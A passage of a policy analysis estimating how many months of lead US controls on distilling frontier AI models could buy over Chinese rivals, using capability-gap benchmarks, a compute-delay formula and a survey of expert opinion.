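Neither OpenAI nor Google provides a clean test of whether hiding reasoning traces holds rivals back. OpenAI hid o1's full traces from the start, so there is no earlier period to compare. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after o1-preview, which suggests that hiding the traces didn't hold it back much, though OpenAI has accused it of getting some of them anyway. Google showed Gemini's traces for a while before hiding them, but by then anyone could download R1 and generate traces with it, so rivals lost only one of several teachers. In a February 2026 letter to Congress, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese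 firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI said that Chinese developers had moved beyond collecting traces to broader methods that combine synthetic data, data cleaning and preference training.

Account closures haven't tested how the companies would do without a teacher model either, because the companies came back. Moonshot's recorded use was much higher in the summer than in the February report. Unless Anthropic revised its earlier count, Alibaba made at least 122 million of its 151 million exchanges after 5 June, when the letter's count ends. According to Infobae, Z.AI first tried to extract the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced public model, but found the defences too strong and turned to the older Opus 4.6. The defences seem to have kept Z.AI from using the better teacher, but it still had a weaker one.

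MiniMax might be the best case to study, because Anthropic watched its campaign from data collection to the model's release. Anthropic could publish which skills MiniMax collected data on and when, and outsiders could then compare the model with its predecessor. If scores rose by 12 points on those skills and by 8 on similar skills MiniMax hadn't targeted, the extra 4 points would be a rough estimate of the benefit of distilling. The estimate would probably be too high, since a company that wants better coding agents will also work on them in other ways. ByteDance and Tencent, which are on neither Anthropic's list nor the agencies', could serve as a comparison group, but the lack of an accusation is weak evidence that they don't distil.

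Hacking ability is a more informative case. In September Anthropic reported no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that, at the end of the month, Anthropic warned that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking. If both statements are right, Z.AI matched a model whose outputs it had never had. Z.AI did have other teachers, since the agencies allege that it had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, and Anthropic recorded its use of Opus. But it seems to have gone beyond what those teachers could demonstrate, as the reinforcement learning experiments would lead us to expect in a field where a program can often check whether an attack worked.

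The largest known interruption to distillation is too recent to judge. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic claimed in October that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99%. A 99% cut would reduce Xiaomi's 400,000 exchanges to 4,000, which is very few for a training set. The same cut would leave Alibaba with 1.5 million from a comparable three months, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. If a small number of good traces is enough for a cold start, the safeguards may hurt small collectors far more than large ones.

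Models released this autumn could draw on data collected before October, so most of the models that could test this are still to come. The reported delay to GLM-5.5 may be an early effect, but the claim rests on one anonymous source. The new restrictions on renting chips took effect on 19 November, only weeks after Anthropic's update, so researchers will find it hard to tell whether a slowdown in 2027 comes from losing a teacher or losing computing power. They could check which abilities are affected, since losing chips should set a company back on most abilities, including mathematics, while losing only its teacher should set it back mainly on the skills it used to collect from that teacher.

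## How many months of lead distillation controls could buy

Nobody has yet observed how long a rival takes to progress without its teacher model. An estimate has to combine how far behind rivals already are with how much longer they would need if they had to do the teacher model's work themselves.

### The gap as measured

Most measurements compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a rough proxy for comparing Chinese models with American ones, because Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and OpenAI and Google release some open ones. But the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese.

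Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5.

The lag is longer for some abilities. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, with those that the British government's AI Security Institute published in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

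| Ability tested | Date | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (ECI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (ECI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber tasks, British tests | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The British range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from the previous November. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

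AISI declined to predict whether open models would soon repeat the large jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April. Less than six months after that jump, Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, so the lag in hacking doesn't seem to have grown much.

All these figures measure the time since a frontier model first had the ability that a rival has now. Controls are meant to lengthen the time until a rival reaches the ability that the frontier has now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated both. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. But if past trends continued, Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until March 2027, 11 months after its release. Extrapolating from Moonshot's and Z.AI's own steeper trends gave just under nine months.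 These forecasts depend on an estimated score for Mythos Preview because it has no official one.

The estimated lead also depends heavily on the choice of test. scaling01 put Kimi K3 only a month and a half behind on another popular index, from the company Artificial Analysis, but that index gives heavy weight to short coding and agent tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers found the model well behind the leading American ones on offensive cyber tasks. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China 6 to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Kimi K3 came out ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, but none of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published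 measured cyber ability.

*How far behind are open models* compares public benchmark results with private tests and suggests that the public benchmarks also understate open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because some of the outside companies that host open models for private testing run them badly.

### Why the gap isn't the effect of distillation

Rivals were distilling when the gap was measured, so it already reflects any help distillation gave them. A four-month gap is consistent with distillation having saved them two weeks or a year.

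The history of the gap doesn't settle the question either. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at about seven months, but the gap has varied widely. SCSP, a Washington think tank, estimates in its October 2026 report *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the ECI gap between American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. The US agencies allege that Chinese companies were distilling throughout 2025, so other causes must have outweighed any help they got from it that year. SCSP also warns that convergence doesn't establish that distillation was the cause.

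Comparing abilities has the same problem. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on science and software tests than on abstract puzzles. This could be because science and software skills are easier to extract through distillation, or because Chinese developers focused their limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

scaling01 looked for a date at which Chinese progress sped up unnaturally and found that it had outpaced American progress on the Artificial Analysis index since around August to October 2025. Distillation is one possible reason. The analyst also suggests that catching up is easier than leading, that developers can train for the abilities this index tests, and that picking the two fastest Chinese companies biases the comparison.

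### Turning extra compute into months

A simple model gives a rough idea of the delay. Suppose a rival's project needs one unit of computing power, and a share $s$ of it goes on post-training that uses a teacher. Without the teacher, that part needs $k$ times as much. The project now needs

$$(1-s)+ks=1+s(k-1)$$

units. If the rival's computing power grows $g$-fold a year, it has $g^{t/12}$ units after $t$ months. It can therefore start the larger project after a delay of

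$$t=\frac{12\,\ln\bigl(1+s(k-1)\bigr)}{\ln g}$$

months. With $s=0.1$ and $k=10$, the project needs 1.9 times as much computing power. At fivefold growth, the rival waits $12\times0.642/1.609$, or about 4.8 months. Other inputs give very different answers:

| Share using a teacher ($s$) | Extra work without one ($k$) | Delay if compute grows 5-fold a year | Delay if it grows 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
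| 10% | 3 times | 1.4 months | 3.2 months |
| 10% | 10 times | 4.8 months | 11 months |
| 30% | 3 times | 3.5 months | 8.1 months |
| 30% | 10 times | 9.8 months | 23 months |

None of these inputs was measured on a real rival. The tenfold figure resembles Alibaba's result for a small model with a much larger teacher, and a flagship close to the frontier would probably save less. The 10% figure is in line with DeepSeek's reported post-training budget, but much of that budget goes to reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which a rival needs whether or not it has a teacher. If only 2% of the compute goes to work that a teacher shortens, even a tenfold increase in that work delays the rival by only 1.2 months.

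The growth rate is just as uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 took $4.0\times10^{24}$ operations to train and that Kimi K2.5, released eight months later, took $5.8\times10^{24}$. That is growth of about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, the 4.8-month delay becomes more than 14 months. The estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, $1.5\times10^{25}$, would imply much faster growth, but it is speculative. A model's training compute is also weak evidence of how many chips its developer could have used.

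Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) weakly suggests that distillation could cut the computing power needed to reach broadly similar ability severalfold. This saving applies to the whole project, so it replaces $1+s(k-1)$ in the formula. If computing power grows fivefold a year, losing a twofold saving would set a developer back about 5 months, and losing a threefold saving about 8.

This is a serious argument for a longer delay than the first row of the table gives, but the evidence comes mostly from students smaller than their teachers. For example, OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the full versions, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Olmo 3 beat similar open models with a sixth of the training tokens, but Epoch AI treats that as an upper bound on the saving from distillation, because distillation was only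 part of the training recipe. A company distilling a large model into a smaller one can save this much, but a rival building a flagship model may not.

### How chip controls change the answer

In the formula, distillation controls increase the compute a rival needs, and chip controls slow the growth of the rival's compute supply. Cutting that growth from fivefold to twofold a year multiplies any delay by $\ln5/\ln2$, or 2.3, so the 4.8-month delay becomes 11 months. The extra six months would require both policies.

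A one-off loss of chips has a smaller effect. If the rival loses a quarter of its computing power but its supply then grows as fast as before, it waits an extra $12\ln(4/3)/\ln5$, or 2.1 months. This wait is added to the 4.8 months rather than multiplying them. The rule on renting chips abroad would therefore lengthen the delay more if it slowed the growth of Chinese capacity for years than if it caused a single loss that domestic chips soon made up.

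Distillation controls and chip controls also reinforce each other. Distillation undercuts chip controls, as Just Security argues, and a shortage of chips makes it harder to replace the teacher model outputs that distillation controls block.

With fixed inputs, distillation controls delay a rival only once. A rival that was four months behind and loses five more stays about nine months behind, rather than losing another five months with every new generation. The gap would keep widening if each generation's new abilities were harder to rebuild than the previous generation's.

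### What the formula leaves out

The rival doesn't have to wait for new chips if it can move existing ones from other work. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. If the final project takes a quarter of a company's compute, a project 1.9 times as large would take 47.5%, leaving 30% less for everything else. The company could start immediately, but running fewer experiments would probably slow its later progress.

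Engineering can take longer than the wait for chips. Epoch AI supposes that a new training run takes about three months even if the developer knows exactly what to do. A small academic team took about seven months to get close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure prediction program. But engineers can build training tasks and try out training recipes while they wait for more chips, so if rebuilding takes four months and the chips take five, the total delay may be close to five months rather than nine.

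Partial enforcement shortens the delay, perhaps by a lot. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Blocking 90% of that would leave 10 billion, still more than twice the 4 billion, while blocking 99% would leave 1 billion, which might not be enough. Rivals can also switch providers. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the US agencies allege that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, so one company's strong defences may achieve little if other companies' defences are weak.

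Open-weight models are another way around the controls. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can freely distil from its model. On the ECI, switching from the best closed teacher to the best open one would mean learning from a model about four months behind. That seems a modest loss for a company well behind the open-weight leaders. The leaders have no better open model to learn from, and if their progress slows, the open models that other companies learn from will improve more slowly too.

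The formula also fails for abilities without a good verifier, where extra attempts don't help and $k$ has no sensible value. For these abilities, the delay depends on how quickly the rival can find experts and organise their work.

### Who thinks the effect is large

American officials and companies say distillation saves a lot of time and money, but they don't say how many months it saves. AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* reports that the agencies believe distillation gives Chinese companies restricted abilities faster and at lower cost. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, similarly claims that the resulting models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*,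 claims that competitors can acquire powerful abilities "in a fraction of the time" it would take to develop them independently.

CNAS gives the most detailed argument for a large effect. Besides citing the loop in which each training stage strengthens the next, it argues that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't keep distilling if it weren't worthwhile. It also quotes Wang Xiang, a Fudan University researcher, who urged Chinese companies to end their "reliance on shortcuts". But outputs from American models are cheap enough that even a small benefit would justify the cost.

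Beren Millidge, who works at the AI developer Zyphra and trains on other models' outputs himself, thinks the effect of distillation is oversold. He says distilled text mainly helps a model get started, and the big gains come from reinforcement learning on its own attempts. Getting the first successes rarely holds developers up. They struggle more with three problems that a teacher's traces don't solve: building varied tasks that a model can't cheat on, coping with unreliable verifiers, and keeping training stable when some attempts come from an older version of the model.

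This is a good argument for a small $s$ and $k$ in mathematics and tested code, where the replications support it. It is less convincing for long tool tasks, where success can be so rare that getting started is the main obstacle. A frontier model can also help write and check training tasks, so losing access to one might slow the engineering that Millidge considers most important.

Nathan Lambert's position is closer to the middle. He expects distilled data to help a rival but not to replace the rival's own reinforcement learning. In Interconnects, he supports stopping companies from breaking into hidden reasoning, which he calls important for the American lead. He opposes broad restrictions on distillation because he expects Chinese companies to keep distilling anyway, while American academics and small companies lose models they rely on.

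Sokhansanj points out that the heaviest recorded users in February didn't have the best models. This supports a more sceptical view, that the evidence is too thin to conclude that distillation has a large effect. Some supporters of controls concede much of this. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, call for sanctions on the companies involved but describe the amount of ability transferred as "unclear and disputed". They note that another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a company's existing training data and don't always improve the result. They still favour acting because the companies currently face almost no penalty, and because even a small lead could become valuable if AI systems start to speed up AI research.

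### Would a cutoff make rivals stronger?

Interconnects presents Kevin Xu's argument that distillation may help keep American companies ahead. A rival that depends on their outputs can stay close behind but never learns the techniques it would need to take the lead. If it lost access, it would fall further behind at first but might then become a more serious competitor.

Part of this is plausible. Epoch AI also thinks copying mainly helps a company catch up, and that the company needs better methods of its own to have a chance of overtaking. Scarcity can encourage such methods. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek's GRPO among the innovations that came from developers with limited computing power.

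But DeepSeek published GRPO in 2024. That same year, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to the company taking large amounts of data from OpenAI. Access to a teacher evidently didn't stop DeepSeek from developing its own methods. Chinese companies already compete hard with one another and run large-scale reinforcement learning, so it isn't clear how a cutoff would motivate them further.

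Chip controls are the closest precedent, and they led to both better methods and more evasion. Just Security lists stockpiling, smuggling, front companies and rented foreign computing power among the responses. A company that loses one source of model outputs may put its effort into finding another. Epoch AI doubts that developers short of computing power innovate faster overall, because testing new ideas takes a lot of it. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from companies with plenty of computing power.

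The delay formula shows how strong the effect would have to be. Better methods act like extra computing power because they achieve more with the same chips. If losing its teacher makes a rival's project 1.9 times as expensive, the rival can make up the loss within a year only if annual growth in its effective computing power rises from 5-fold to 9.5-fold. That seems far too much to expect from added motivation. Over three years, annual growth of 6.2-fold would be enough, which is at least conceivable.

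If the project becomes only 1.2 times as expensive, 6-fold growth makes up the loss in one year. A cutoff is therefore most likely to backfire where the teacher was saving the rival little. Where the teacher saves a lot, a cutoff would backfire only if the rival made faster progress for years than it could have made while distilling, and American companies failed to copy its new methods. Chinese developers have published many of their methods so far, and a rival that stopped publishing would lose the help of outsiders who test and improve its methods.
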